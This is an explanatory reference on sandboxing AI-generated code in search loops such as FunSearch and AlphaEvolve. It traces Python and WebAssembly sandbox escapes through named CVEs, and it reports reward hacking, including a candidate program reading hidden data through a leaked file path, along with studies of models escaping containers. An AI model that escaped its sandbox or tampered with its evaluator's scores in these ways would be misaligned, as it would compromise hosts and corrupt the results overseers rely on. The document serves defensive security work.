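# How well language-level sandboxes contain code written by AI search

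## What does a sandbox do, and what is code search?

A sandbox is an environment that runs code while limiting what the code can read, change or contact. Web browsers use sandboxes to run scripts from unknown sites, and cloud companies use them to run their customers' programs. The host is the program or machine that runs the sandbox and is supposed to be protected by it. An escape happens when code in the sandbox gains access the sandbox should have denied.

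A language-level sandbox enforces its limits through the programming language, its interpreter or its runtime, not through the operating system or hardware. Its appeal is mostly convenience. In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) describe products that load a whole Python interpreter into the application itself, so developers have no separate service or container to operate.

Code search is an automated loop that writes programs, runs them, scores them and uses the scores to write better ones. It needs a sandbox because a search may produce a million programs, too many for anyone to read before they run. NVIDIA's *Sandbox for code execution*, a documentation page for a pipeline that runs model-written Python, says the pipeline executes "arbitrary code that we do not have full control over". It also warns that the supplied sandbox, a local container, is "not fully secure",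 and advises users to set up a virtual machine.

### FunSearch, step by step

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is old for this field, but its successors keep its basic design and it is simple enough to describe in full. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, the task of finding the largest set of vectors in $\mathbb{Z}_3^n$ (lists of *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2) in which no three vectors sum to zero or, geometrically, no three points lie on a line.

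The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that does not break the rule. They left one function open, the one that assigns each vector its priority, and the search writes that function. One round goes like this:

1. A database of earlier programs picks two versions of the function, favouring high-scoring and short ones. It places them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and adds the header of an empty third version.
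2. A language model fills in the body of the third version. The model's own weights never change.
3. An evaluator runs the completed program for each dimension *n* of interest, under limits on time and memory. It discards any program that exceeds the limits or returns an invalid set.
4. The evaluator scores each surviving program by the size of the sets it built.
5. The database stores the program with its score, and later prompts can draw on it.

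A candidate program is one that the search has produced but not yet scored. The evaluator is the code that runs it and gives it a score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 samplers, which query the model, alongside 150 evaluators, and drew on the order of a million samples. They split the database of programs into "islands" that evolved separately. Every four hours, the system emptied the worse half of the islands and reseeded each with a top program from a surviving island, to keep the search from converging on one mediocre idea. In eight dimensions, the system found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any such set known before, though only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

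The third step is the one that matters for containment. Limits on time and memory stop a runaway program from stalling the search, but they don't restrict which files the program opens or which machines it contacts, so a sandbox has to restrict both.

### Later loops

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop on a larger scale. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, used millions of samples from small models, and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and improves as the underlying model improves. Its prompts can include the results of running earlier programs, and one evaluation can take hours on many accelerators at once.

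Several of these changes weaken the case for a language-level sandbox. Restrictions built into Python don't apply to programs in other languages, and a program that needs an accelerator must have some access to that hardware. The user typically supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains for AlphaEvolve, so its soundness depends on whoever wrote it for that problem. Many people now write evaluators. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists a growing collection of open-source frameworks similar to AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and identifies tuning code for graphics processors, where running time is the score, as a particularly active use.

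In FunSearch, the model's code runs only when the evaluator scores it. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools, also runs code between scorings. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one file for the candidate program and another for experiments. The agent could run its experiments up to ten times before submitting a candidate for scoring. A run scored 90 submissions, so it could include up to 900 further executions of code that was never scored. Other agents have a shell, a command line that can start any program on the machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a shell, a network connection and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container.

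Reinforcement learning on coding tasks is also code search, but it uses the score to adjust the model's weights. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Amazon. An agent receives a report of a software fault and a copy of the faulty code, then runs commands and edits files in a sandbox over many turns. When it stops, the training program extracts the changes, applies them to a clean copy in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The test result becomes the reward. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. A researcher can delete a bad program from FunSearch's database, but in reinforcement learning whatever earned the reward becomes a tendency of the model itself, which is much harder to remove.

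### Layers of isolation

Several kinds of software can enforce a sandbox's limits. The list below starts with the layer closest to the program.

- Language: the interpreter enforces the limits, or code running inside the interpreter does, for example by refusing to load modules that open files.
- Language runtime: the software that executes compiled code enforces them, as when a runtime for WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, checks that a program stays within its own block of memory.
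- System-call filter: the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces a list of permitted system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, for example to open a file; on Linux this feature is seccomp.
- Container: the same kernel gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and users, while every container on the machine normally shares that one kernel.
- User-space kernel: a separate program such as gVisor enforces the limits by answering system calls itself, so that far fewer of them reach the real kernel.
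- Virtual machine: a hypervisor, with help from the processor, enforces the limits around a complete guest system with its own kernel; a microVM, such as one run by Firecracker, is a small version built to start quickly and expose few devices.
- Network: a firewall or proxy enforces limits on egress, which is any route by which code in the sandbox can send data to outside systems.

In this reference, "language-level sandbox" means the first two layers. The enforcer there usually runs in the same process as the program it restrains, so a mistake in the enforcer can give the program all of that process's permissions. A seccomp filter or a container moves enforcement into the kernel, which the program can reach only through system calls. A virtual machine adds a second kernel for the program to run on, and a program that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the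 host.

Network rules work alongside any of these layers, provided the program cannot edit them. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the network controls for its coding agents in a privileged companion process that the agents cannot modify. Combining layers is normal practice. The training system in *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, pairs gVisor with restricted network access. However, the protection a layer provides depends largely on its configuration. The containers that Yan and colleagues describe block outgoing traffic when the network guard is on, but they run model-written code as the administrator and set no seccomp profile.

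### Two boundaries

Code search needs two boundaries to contain the programs it runs. The host boundary protects the machine and everything attached to it, and the score boundary protects the score the evaluator assigns. Ordinary sandboxing addresses the host boundary, and a sandbox can enforce it perfectly while a program still tampers with its score.

Failure at the score boundary is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task that the score should measure. Some reward hacking needs no technical flaw, only a gap in the task description. A harness exploit is reward hacking that uses a flaw in the evaluator or its surroundings, such as one that lets a candidate program read the answers or alter the tests. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and draws a similar distinction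 between systems that followed the literal wording of a task and systems that broke the intended constraints of their environment.

Du and colleagues explain that the score boundary deserves equal care in reinforcement learning because a model learns from whatever reward the test run returns. That reward is therefore "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier" (their word for the evaluator). They treat isolation and "reward integrity" as separate design problems with separate defences.

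In the *AgenticEvolve* experiments, both boundaries rested on rules alone. Candidate programs and analysis scripts ran as ordinary processes on the host, with no operating-system sandbox. In an early run, a candidate program located data it was not supposed to have, using a file path revealed by an error message. Peng and colleagues then cut down the error messages and repeated the affected runs. Agents still tried to reach hidden data, but an audit found that none had succeeded. Such an audit can protect a published result, but it can't protect the host because it happens after the code has run.

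The two boundaries can also conflict. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults with tests, under different conditions. Fifteen received different verdicts depending on the conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Tightening the host boundary had changed the verdicts on unchanged code, so anyone who blocks network access has to check that the tests still measure what they did before.

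### What the program can reach

An ordinary intruder starts outside the victim's machine and has to find a way to run code on it. Much of computer security, from passwords to email attachment filtering, exists to prevent that first step. Code search deliberately runs the code that the AI writes, so code execution is, as Marchand and colleagues put it, "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation".

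Running code may be able to reach files, credentials, other machines on the network and every system call that the kernel accepts. What it can reach depends as much on what surrounds the sandbox as on the sandbox's own strength. Tokarev and Pearl compare two machines that run the same software. A developer's test process with no secrets is a poor target, while a job that publishes software releases may hold signing keys and passwords. Removing the keys limits the damage from an escape without making the sandbox any stronger.

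How hard a program tests the boundaries depends on what wrote it. Blind search is at one extreme. Classical genetic programming, as Peng and colleagues describe it, recombines and mutates code "without knowledge of what it computes". FunSearch is close to that extreme. Its model had learned the patterns of human code, so its changes were far from random, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it used little context about the problem and served mainly as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs". This kind of search finds flaws by chance and keeps one only if it raises the score. It therefore tests the score boundary constantly and the host boundary only by accident, though such an accident can still delete files.

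A capable model can recognise a flaw and exploit it over several steps, even when only the last step is rewarded. The candidate program that followed a path taken from an error message is a small example, since random mutation is unlikely to have produced it. Marchand and colleagues tested this ability directly by telling models to escape from a container without saying which weakness it had. The models found and used weaknesses that the researchers had put there. Because a search loop does not tell models to escape, the result is evidence that they can, but little evidence that they would try to without being told. However, a loop that rewards high scores gives them a reason to escape wherever doing so would raise the score. Dharna and colleagues argue that the emergent abilities of modern models can "supercharge" the older failures of reward-driven systems.

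Whether a flaw is already public also matters. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and an operator can usually fix a listed vulnerability by installing an update. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone first uses it, so no update exists yet. Marchand and colleagues built their test entirely from documented kinds of flaw, because the set of possible zero-days is open-ended and keeps changing. Success on the test therefore shows skill with known weaknesses, but not how often a model would find a new one. The catalogue is also incomplete. Tokarev and Pearl found that the Python restrictions in seven products all left a route to the surrounding runtime, but their reports led to only four CVEs.

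A short list of CVEs is therefore a weak reason to trust a sandbox. The stronger standard is containment assurance, which is the evidence that a sandbox will hold against a stated kind of code for a stated number of runs. The kind of code matters because a sandbox may hold through a million short functions from a model with little context and then fail against a single agent with a shell. The number of runs matters because a few hundred sessions with that agent without incident would be weak evidence for a service that starts 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks.

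## Why do restrictions written inside Python keep failing?

Most attempts to restrict Python from the inside work by removing names. In the traditional method, which Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2009), described in a mailing list thread, the host runs the untrusted code with a reduced dictionary of built-in functions and replaces the import function with one that loads only approved modules. The name `open`, which normally refers to the function that opens files, is then undefined, and using it raises an error.

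However, a name is only one way to reach an object. Removing the name leaves the object in place, and other objects still refer to it. A Python function refers to the global names of the module that defined it. An exception refers to a traceback, which records where the error happened. The traceback refers to stack frames, which hold the variables of each function call, and each frame refers to its caller's frame. Debuggers and error reports depend on these references. A program can start from a harmless object and follow these references to something the sandbox had hidden.

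Stack frames are especially dangerous because the host is usually a Python program running in the same process. A restricted program that gets from its own frame to its caller's frame can reach the host's variables. In code search the caller is the evaluator, so this access could breach the score boundary as well as the host boundary.

A designer can try to close these routes with a denylist of forbidden features or an allowlist of permitted ones. A denylist permits everything it doesn't name, so it fails whenever its author forgets something or Python gains something new. An allowlist blocks new features until somebody approves them, but approving a feature permits everything it can do, including anything the reviewer did not notice.

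Real Python sandboxes mix allowlists and denylists. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011), written by the developer of the sandbox pysandbox, explains that it had an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes. Built-in functions are few enough to list, but attributes are not, because any program can define new ones, and attributes hold the references to other objects.

### rexec and pysandbox

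Python once included its own sandbox, a module called rexec. According to its documentation page, Python's *rexec*, the module removed three built-in functions by name, on the grounds that "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless", and had an allowlist of 18 built-in modules. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used rexec to run small programs from web pages. By default, restricted code could read any file on the machine but write none, which would expose any test answers stored there.

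Python 2.2 broke the rexec module's restrictions by introducing new-style classes, a redesign of Python's object system. The interpreter's checks on restricted code covered only old-style classes. In the mailing list thread *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, a developer showed that restricted code could modify a new-style class but not an old-style one. Van Rossum disabled the module in January 2003 with a log message that begins "Sabotage rexec.py" (gvanrossum, 2003, *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47*). Later that year, Hylton (2003) explained the underlying problem in *rexec.py unuseable*, writing that newer Python features "were designed without taking rexec into account". Python 3 removed the module.

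In 2009 a developer known as Tav proposed reviving the idea with a six-line patch, believing that only two or three attributes leaked. Benjamin Peterson objected in van Rossum's thread that changes to the language "will surely introduce new subtle ways to circumvent the guard". Tav also published a sandbox and challenged Python's core developers to break it, and it was soon broken.

Victor Stinner, another Python developer, thought the idea worth saving and built pysandbox on it. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) recounts what followed. Version 1.0 came out in June 2010, and a bot in a French chat channel ran visitors' code in it, mostly for people who wanted to escape the sandbox. Three months later, somebody discovered that restricted code could change the sandbox's own functions by altering the dictionary of built-in functions. Stinner blocked several ordinary dictionary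 operations to prevent this, but somebody immediately found another way to alter the dictionary.

A public security challenge in 2013 uncovered two more flaws in less than a day. One lay in Python's error reports, which display the offending line of source code. By making Python report an error in a chosen file, restricted code could read that file line by line, even though the sandbox had removed the function for opening files. The other flaw let restricted code follow a traceback through the stack frames to the trusted part of the program.

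Stinner fixed both flaws and then abandoned the approach, calling it "broken by design". The error-report flaw had convinced him. A sandbox inside the interpreter has to guard against every feature that might access a file on the program's behalf, and the core of Python 3.4 contained more than 126,000 lines of C. The protections had also made the language nearly useless, since they forbade even deleting an entry from a dictionary. Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, and the archived repository, vstinner's *pysandbox*, still carries the warning "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

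### A small namespace on a large interpreter

Stinner repeated the argument in 2016, when a developer named Jon invited people to break another Python sandbox. Stinner wrote that the string type alone relies on about 20,000 lines of C, even though a namespace may look tiny, and that one line giving access to the real namespace is enough to defeat the sandbox.

D'Aprano (2016) disputed this in *Challenge*, arguing that a restricted program cannot call lines of C. It can call 44 string methods, and the one that checks whether a text consists of digits returns only true or false, whatever happens inside it. Jon could therefore audit what each method returns and block the few that return something dangerous. D'Aprano conceded one possible threat, a bug that corrupts memory and lets the program run its own machine code.

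D'Aprano is right about most of the 44 methods, and his reasoning remains the best case for a small allowlist. But one of the methods formats text, and Stinner had found within a few minutes that it could read attributes the sandbox was supposed to hide. This was not yet an escape, but it was a hole in the kind of list D'Aprano proposed to audit. Stinner (2016) added in *Challenge*, another message in the same discussion, that replacing Python's attribute-reading function and inspecting the program's syntax was not enough either, because a program can reach the same attributes through a dictionary.

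### How RestrictedPython rewrites a program

RestrictedPython is the most durable attempt to solve this problem. It grew up with Zope, a framework for building websites, and its changelog goes back to 2004. Rather than hide names, it rewrites the program so that sensitive operations pass through functions that the host controls. RestrictedPython's *Contributing* guide and RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* describe the procedure:

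1. Python's parser turns the source code into a syntax tree, in which each operation or piece of grammar is a node.
2. RestrictedPython visits every node and refuses any kind of node for which its maintainers have written no rule.
3. It replaces sensitive operations with calls to guard functions. The expression `x.foo + x[0]` becomes, roughly, `_getattr(x, 'foo') + _getitem(x, 0)`.
4. Python compiles the altered tree into bytecode, the form that the interpreter executes.
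5. The host runs the bytecode with a dictionary containing the guard functions and built-in functions that it has chosen.

This improves on pysandbox in two ways. Code usually follows a reference by reading an attribute, and a guard checks each such read. It also rejects new Python syntax by default, so its syntax rules form a true allowlist.

The rules for attributes are weaker. The standard guard blocks the format method of strings and any attribute whose name starts with an underscore, Python's usual mark for internal details. It blocks other dangerous attributes only if they are on a separate denylist, which the maintainers update by hand for each version of Python.

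### Four flaws and what the designers had missed

The first of four flaws, CVE-2023-37271, arose because RestrictedPython's guard judged attributes by whether their names began with an underscore. Xiao, in *CVE-2023-37271*, describes finding it with Laurence Lee during a 2023 hacking contest, whose organisers had apparently meant players to use an older flaw. A generator, which produces its results one at a time, refers to its own stack frame. The attributes that lead from there to other frames have no leading underscore, so the guard allowed them, and a program could follow them past the point where the host had called RestrictedPython. The flaw received a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Tav had set out to close this leak, among others, in 2009 on Python's development list.

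CVE-2023-41039 involved text formatting, the weakness Stinner had pointed to seven years earlier. A format string is a template with gaps for values, and it can name an attribute of a value, which Python's formatting code then fetches. RestrictedPython's rewriter treated the format string as plain text, so it inserted no guard. The designers had guarded attribute access in the program's syntax but missed a second implementation of it inside the interpreter. According to GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a list of the project's published flaws, every known version was vulnerable.

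The maintainers fixed that flaw, but the mistake recurred. In September 2026 GCVE published CVE-2026-76825, which involves a formatting class from Python's standard library. If the host's policy makes the class available, it reads attributes while bypassing the guards. The older flaw in Xiao's contest, from 2021, involved the same class.

CVE-2025-22153 came from a bug in CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Python 3.11 introduced exception groups, which let a program handle several errors together, along with new syntax for catching them. RestrictedPython began allowing the syntax in version 6.0. Its maintainers had reviewed the grammar, but the C code that implements it contained a type confusion bug, which meant CPython could mistake one kind of object for another. RestrictedPython's guards could not prevent this. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), the maintainers believed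 that Python itself should fix the bug, and they removed the syntax from RestrictedPython in the meantime. The bug is close to the exception that D'Aprano had conceded.

CVE-2026-55830, fixed in June 2026, let a program replace the guards that RestrictedPython relies on. Rewritten code calls each guard by name, so RestrictedPython must stop a program from reusing those names. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026), it checked the names of ordinary arguments, keyword-only arguments and both kinds of variable-length argument, but not positional-only arguments, which callers can pass only by position. A program could therefore give a positional-only argument a guard's name, and its rewritten operations would call that argument instead of the host's guard.

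Two of the four flaws depend on syntax newer than RestrictedPython's design: exception groups, added in Python 3.11, and positional-only arguments, added in Python 3.8 in 2019. The rule against unknown nodes didn't block exception groups because the maintainers had deliberately allowed them. It never applied to positional-only arguments because Python added them as a new field on the existing node for argument lists, and that gap stayed open for more than six years. The frame and formatting flaws used features that had been in Python for a decade or more.

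A new version of Python can also weaken a sandbox without changing the language's syntax. Since version 3.10, the exception for a missing attribute has carried a reference to the object that lacked it. In November 2021, RestrictedPython's maintainers reported that they had audited the Python 3.10 changelog and found nothing that required action, according to the project's changelog on its Python Package Index page, *RestrictedPython*. Three years later, that reference was the subject of CVE-2024-47532, a vulnerability that could leak protected information.

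RestrictedPython's maintainers are careful. They allowed the statement `...`, which is only a placeholder, in May 2019, withdrew it four months later because they had not established its security implications, and allowed it again only in 2026. But they must repeat this kind of review for every version of Python, whose designers have other priorities. When they allowed RestrictedPython to be used with Python 3.15 in May 2026, they warned in the changelog that nobody had yet done a security audit.

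### Sandboxes for workflows and agents

Newer products have repeated this history faster. n8n, a platform for automating business workflows, lets users add steps written in Python. *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) describes how n8n restricts this code. A checker inspects the syntax tree, the default settings forbid all imports, and a denylist removes 22 built-in names, including the usual functions for reading attributes and opening files.

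Nehorai's team at the security company JFrog bypassed all of these restrictions in CVE-2026-0863. The denylist still allowed text formatting, and its designers had not accounted for the reference that Python 3.10 added to exceptions. Both mistakes had already appeared in RestrictedPython's published CVEs.

The language-level sandbox failed in both of n8n's execution modes, but the damage depended on where the code ran. According to *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, internal mode runs the Python process on the main n8n machine, so an escape can lead to a takeover of the whole installation. External mode runs it in a separate container, which "significantly reduces the vulnerability impact".

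More escapes followed within months:

- In early February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) reported that users could break out of the Python step and run code outside it.
- Later that month, NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* attributed another escape to built-in objects that the sandbox had not sufficiently restricted.
- In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) described an escape that gave a user full control of code execution in the runner's container.
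- In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) described another with the same result, and GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) reported a way around the syntax checker into the runner's own module.

For users who could not update immediately, the February NVD entry suggested letting only fully trusted people edit workflows, or disabling code steps. A code search loop can't use either workaround, because it has to run code written by a model that isn't fully trusted.

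The smolagents library, from the AI company Hugging Face, comes closer to code search because its agents act by writing Python. Its local executor runs that code on the host under its own restrictions. In July 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) reported that code could escape through modules and functions the executor had approved, a failure of the allowlist. In September, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reported the opposite failure, in which the executor did not fully check attributes whose names begin and end with double underscores. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* later listed an incomplete fix for that flaw, as well as a separate flaw that let code send network requests from the host, which opens a route for egress.

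According to OSV, an attacker would need prompt injection, meaning text planted to trick the agent into writing malicious code. That assumes the model wouldn't otherwise write such code, but in code search it might, because such code can raise its score.

JavaScript has the same problem. n8n evaluates short JavaScript expressions behind several layers of checks, and in CVE-2026-1470 Nehorai bypassed them with a statement that JavaScript's designers had long discouraged but never removed. The statement changes which object a name refers to, so the checker's analysis didn't match what the interpreter ran. Sandbox authors have to know the whole language, because flaws can come from new features, as in the Python case, or obsolete ones, as here.

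### Memory and time

Even a perfect set of name restrictions would leave the host exposed to programs that never finish or use up its memory, because such programs don't need any forbidden names. Python's documentation for rexec acknowledged this limit. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of an old guide to rexec point out that a single short line is enough to create an endless loop or an enormous string.

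Programs in a search loop often hang, and time limits set inside Python don't reliably stop them. Pysandbox had a timeout at first, but Stinner removed it because it could not interrupt long calculations in C functions. Much scientific Python uses such functions for heavy numerical work, so this problem would come up often in a search for mathematical programs.

The guide recommended starting a child process, having the operating system cap its memory and processor time, and letting the parent wait for a result until a deadline. Stinner's unfinished redesign of pysandbox also moved untrusted code into a child process, mainly so that a crash would not bring down the whole application. He wrote that there were too many ways to crash Python with common types and functions.

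Crashes can also be a security matter. In the 2009 thread, van Rossum did not mind them on Google's App Engine, a service that ran customers' programs, because it restarted the process. Greg Ewing replied that code able to crash the interpreter might also corrupt memory without crashing it. Van Rossum then narrowed his claim to one kind of crash, which stops the process immediately and leaves nothing to exploit. He could accept such crashes because App Engine also had an outer sandbox, which he expected to limit the damage if Tav's restrictions failed.

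When the candidate program runs in its own child process, the operating system can restrict it with a seccomp filter or a container, without analyzing its Python code. A child process with limits does not replace a sandbox by itself.

### Where the approach fits

RestrictedPython's maintainers write in its PyPI entry that it is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment", but that it helps to define an environment for running untrusted code. In their explanation of the idea behind it, they recommend additional measures to protect the application and the server. The host must also supply most of the policy, because the library "only provides the raw material for restricted execution".

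RestrictedPython is better suited to its original setting, where the people writing the code are usually trusted. When Zope released fixes for a flaw in RestrictedPython, its developers noted that normally only administrators may add or edit the affected code. Ambidexterity's *About RestrictedPython*, written for an add-on to the website system Plone, calls the restrictions "a safety net for programmers" who do not know the security model. A guard will usually catch an honest mistake, such as a forgotten permission check. The administrator who made it has no wish to defeat the guard and could do more damage by other means.

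In code search, by contrast, nobody vouches for the author of a candidate program, and the search may find a mistake in the guards by chance, or a capable model may recognise one. A model may have learned about several of the flaws above from detailed public accounts. RestrictedPython could still filter out obviously unsuitable programs before they reach a real sandbox, though it would also reject harmless programs that use syntax its maintainers have not reviewed.

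A tiny expression language is a stronger option. If it offers only numbers, arithmetic and a few mathematical functions, with no attributes or text formatting, a program has no references to follow. D'Aprano's audit then becomes practical, because a reviewer can check what every operation returns. But a small language can still be unsafe if it keeps text formatting, as asteval and Jinja both did. The small expression library asteval mishandled format strings in a way that allowed an escape, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026). Jinja, a language for web page templates, had a sandbox that caught direct calls to the string formatting method, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* describes how a template could store the method and have another function call it.

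Such a language suits a search for formulas, where every useful answer is an expression over known variables. It might express some priority functions like those FunSearch evolved, but not any that need loops or data structures. It cannot express the whole files that AlphaEvolve edits. The restriction also limits what the search can discover, so it works only where the operator knows in advance what form a good answer will take.

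PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, leaves the language largely unchanged. Coghlan (2014) explained in *Reviving restricted mode?* that PyPy's sandboxed interpreter sends every request for system access to a separate host process, which decides whether to grant it. A candidate program can therefore explore every object in its interpreter and still find no direct way to open a file. In *Sandboxing Python*, Stinner (2012) quoted a PyPy supporter who argued that this design leaves far less code to review than CPython does. Stinner agreed that it looked better, but noted that some people still using CPython needed security.

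Of the designs here that run ordinary Python, PyPy's comes closest to meeting the needs of open-ended search, because its safety depends on the outside process and the policy that process applies, rather than on anticipating every route through Python's objects. Stinner had heard that this policy was very hard to write, but admitted to never having examined PyPy's sandbox. For a short mathematical function, the policy can refuse almost everything. A program that needs compiled libraries, temporary files or a graphics processor requires exceptions, and each exception exposes another part of the host to the program.

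## What does WebAssembly guarantee, and where has it failed?

PyPy's sandboxed interpreter denies a program direct access to the system and passes every request to an outside process. WebAssembly does something similar for compiled code. Browser makers designed it to let web pages run programs written in languages such as C and Rust at close to full speed, and servers now run it too. A file of WebAssembly code is called a module.

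WebAssembly is a language-level sandbox that usually runs in the same process as its host. Its rules apply to basic operations, such as reading memory or jumping to another instruction, which are few enough to check every one, whereas restrictions on Python have to cover a whole language of objects that refer to one another.

### How the restrictions work

The runtime validates a whole module before running any of it. It checks that every instruction receives values of the right type and that every function and jump target the code refers to exists, and it rejects the module if a check fails. The program cannot change its instructions afterwards, because the runtime stores them separately from the program's data.

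Each module normally has its own linear memory, a single array of bytes numbered from zero. An address in the program is a position in this array, so the program cannot refer to a location in the host's memory. The runtime finds the real location by adding the position to the array's starting address. This is safe only if the position lies inside the array, so every read and write needs a bounds check.

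Memory comes in pages of 65,536 bytes, and a program with one page can use addresses 0 to 65,535. Suppose it tries to read four bytes starting at address 65,533. The starting address is valid, but the read covers bytes 65,533 to 65,536, and the last of these lies outside the array and could hold the host's data. For an access of $s$ bytes at address $a$ in a memory of $n$ bytes, the rule is therefore

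$$a + s \le n$$

Here $65{,}533 + 4 = 65{,}537$, which is more than 65,536, so the runtime must stop the program with an error called a trap. The highest address at which the program may read four bytes is 65,532. The runtime must also use more than 32 bits for the addition. With only 32, the sum of 4,294,967,294 and 4 would wrap round to 2 and pass the test.

A runtime can make this comparison explicitly before each access. With 32-bit addresses, it can instead reserve enough of the process's address space to cover every address the program could produce, and leave the part beyond the array inaccessible. The processor's memory protection then blocks any access outside the array, and the runtime turns the fault into a trap, so no comparison is needed. Newer 64-bit memories have too many possible addresses for this method, so they need explicit checks.

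WebAssembly also restricts where a program can jump. Within a function, code can only branch to points that the runtime has validated. To call a function chosen at run time, a program gives an index into a table, and the runtime checks both the index and the function's type. Return addresses are stored outside linear memory, so an attacker who overwrites that memory can't redirect a return to code of their choice, as they often can in an ordinary C program.

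Finally, a module cannot make system calls. It lists the functions it needs from outside, and the host decides what to supply for each. Many hosts use WASI, a standard set of functions for files, clocks and similar services, but a host can supply nothing, in which case the program can only compute.

These rules protect the host from the module, but they don't protect the module's data from its own code. If an operator puts a candidate program and the scoring code in the same module, the program may be able to overwrite its score without leaving the sandbox. To prevent this, the program and the scoring code need separate memories.

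The format sets no limit on running time either, so runtimes add one. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime for servers, can interrupt a program at a deadline or give it a budget of "fuel" that each instruction uses up. This is more dependable than the timeout in pysandbox, but work the host does for the program must be counted separately. In December 2026, the security company OffSeq listed a low-severity Wasmtime flaw in which certain requests used no fuel and could stall the host.

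The sandbox can fail if a bug in the runtime or its compiler breaks one of these rules. It can also fail with every rule intact if the host supplies a function that gives the sandboxed code too much access. Updates can fix a compiler bug, but an overly permissive host function usually requires a design change.

### Twelve advisories in one release

Wasmtime translates WebAssembly into machine code before running it, which makes it faster. The limits on a program then depend on the instructions the compiler generated. If the compiler gets a bounds check wrong, no other part of the WebAssembly sandbox will catch the mistake. Wasmtime's two main compilers are Cranelift, the default, and Winch, which is newer.

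On 9 April 2026, the Wasmtime team released fixes for 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the project's own account, credits AI tools with finding 11 of the bugs. A user found the twelfth, a low-severity bug in the latest version, during ordinary use.

Team members from three companies and the University of California, San Diego spent three weeks on the search. They built a system of several AI agents that looked for flaws in Wasmtime's code and then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw with a working test. They concentrated on the compilers and on runtime code that uses "unsafe" Rust, where the programming language doesn't guarantee memory safety. The 11 flaws were spread across these parts:

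| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws | Severity | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 4 | 1 critical, 2 moderate, 1 low | Access to host memory, crashes, leaks of host data |
| Cranelift compiler | 2 | 1 critical, 1 moderate | Access to host memory, crashes |
| Passing text between components | 3 | 3 moderate | Reads or writes out of bounds, crashes |
| Other runtime code | 2 | 1 moderate, 1 low | Crashes, leaks between programs |

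The critical flaw in Cranelift affected ARM64 processors, which many phones and a growing share of servers use. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), the compiler could calculate the same address in two ways and get two different results. The program then checked one address and used the other. In the example above, it would check address 100 and then read at 65,533. A program could use the mistake to read and write any of the host's memory.

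This flaw required 64-bit memories and a configuration without Wasmtime's protections against Spectre, an attack described below. Those protections are on by default, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, the Julia programming language's copy of the advisory. The rating of 9.0 out of 10 therefore describes the damage in a vulnerable configuration, and many installations were never exposed.

According to JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1361*, the critical flaw in Winch was that the compiler kept a 32-bit address in a 64-bit register and assumed the upper half was zero, when it could contain leftover data. A program could then reach host memory beyond its array, even past the inaccessible range that normally catches such errors. The team demonstrated this on ARM64. Winch's code for x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers, relied on the same assumption, but the attack there remained theoretical.

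Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination most used in production and most closely examined by developers. ARM64 had received less testing. Wasmtime relies on a Google service for continuous fuzzing (feeding software many generated inputs to expose bugs), and that service has no ARM64 machines. The Bytecode Alliance does not know whether fuzzing on ARM64 would have caught the flaws. The project's fuzzing missed the three text-handling flaws because they involved invalid text and it tested only valid text.

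One of the low-severity flaws deserves more attention in code search than its rating suggests, because it could leak data between programs. It affects a pool of memory slots that Wasmtime can reuse for one program after another, which suits a search that starts many short programs. RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'* includes a leak of the same kind with a 2022 advisory number, which was rated high at the time. Such a leak might leave the host unharmed and still make a score invalid, for example if one program's memory had contained the test answers.

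The AI search found fewer new flaws after its first week and none after its second. Events later in the year suggested that this was because the tools had reached their limit, rather than because few serious bugs remained.

### Why verification missed a critical flaw

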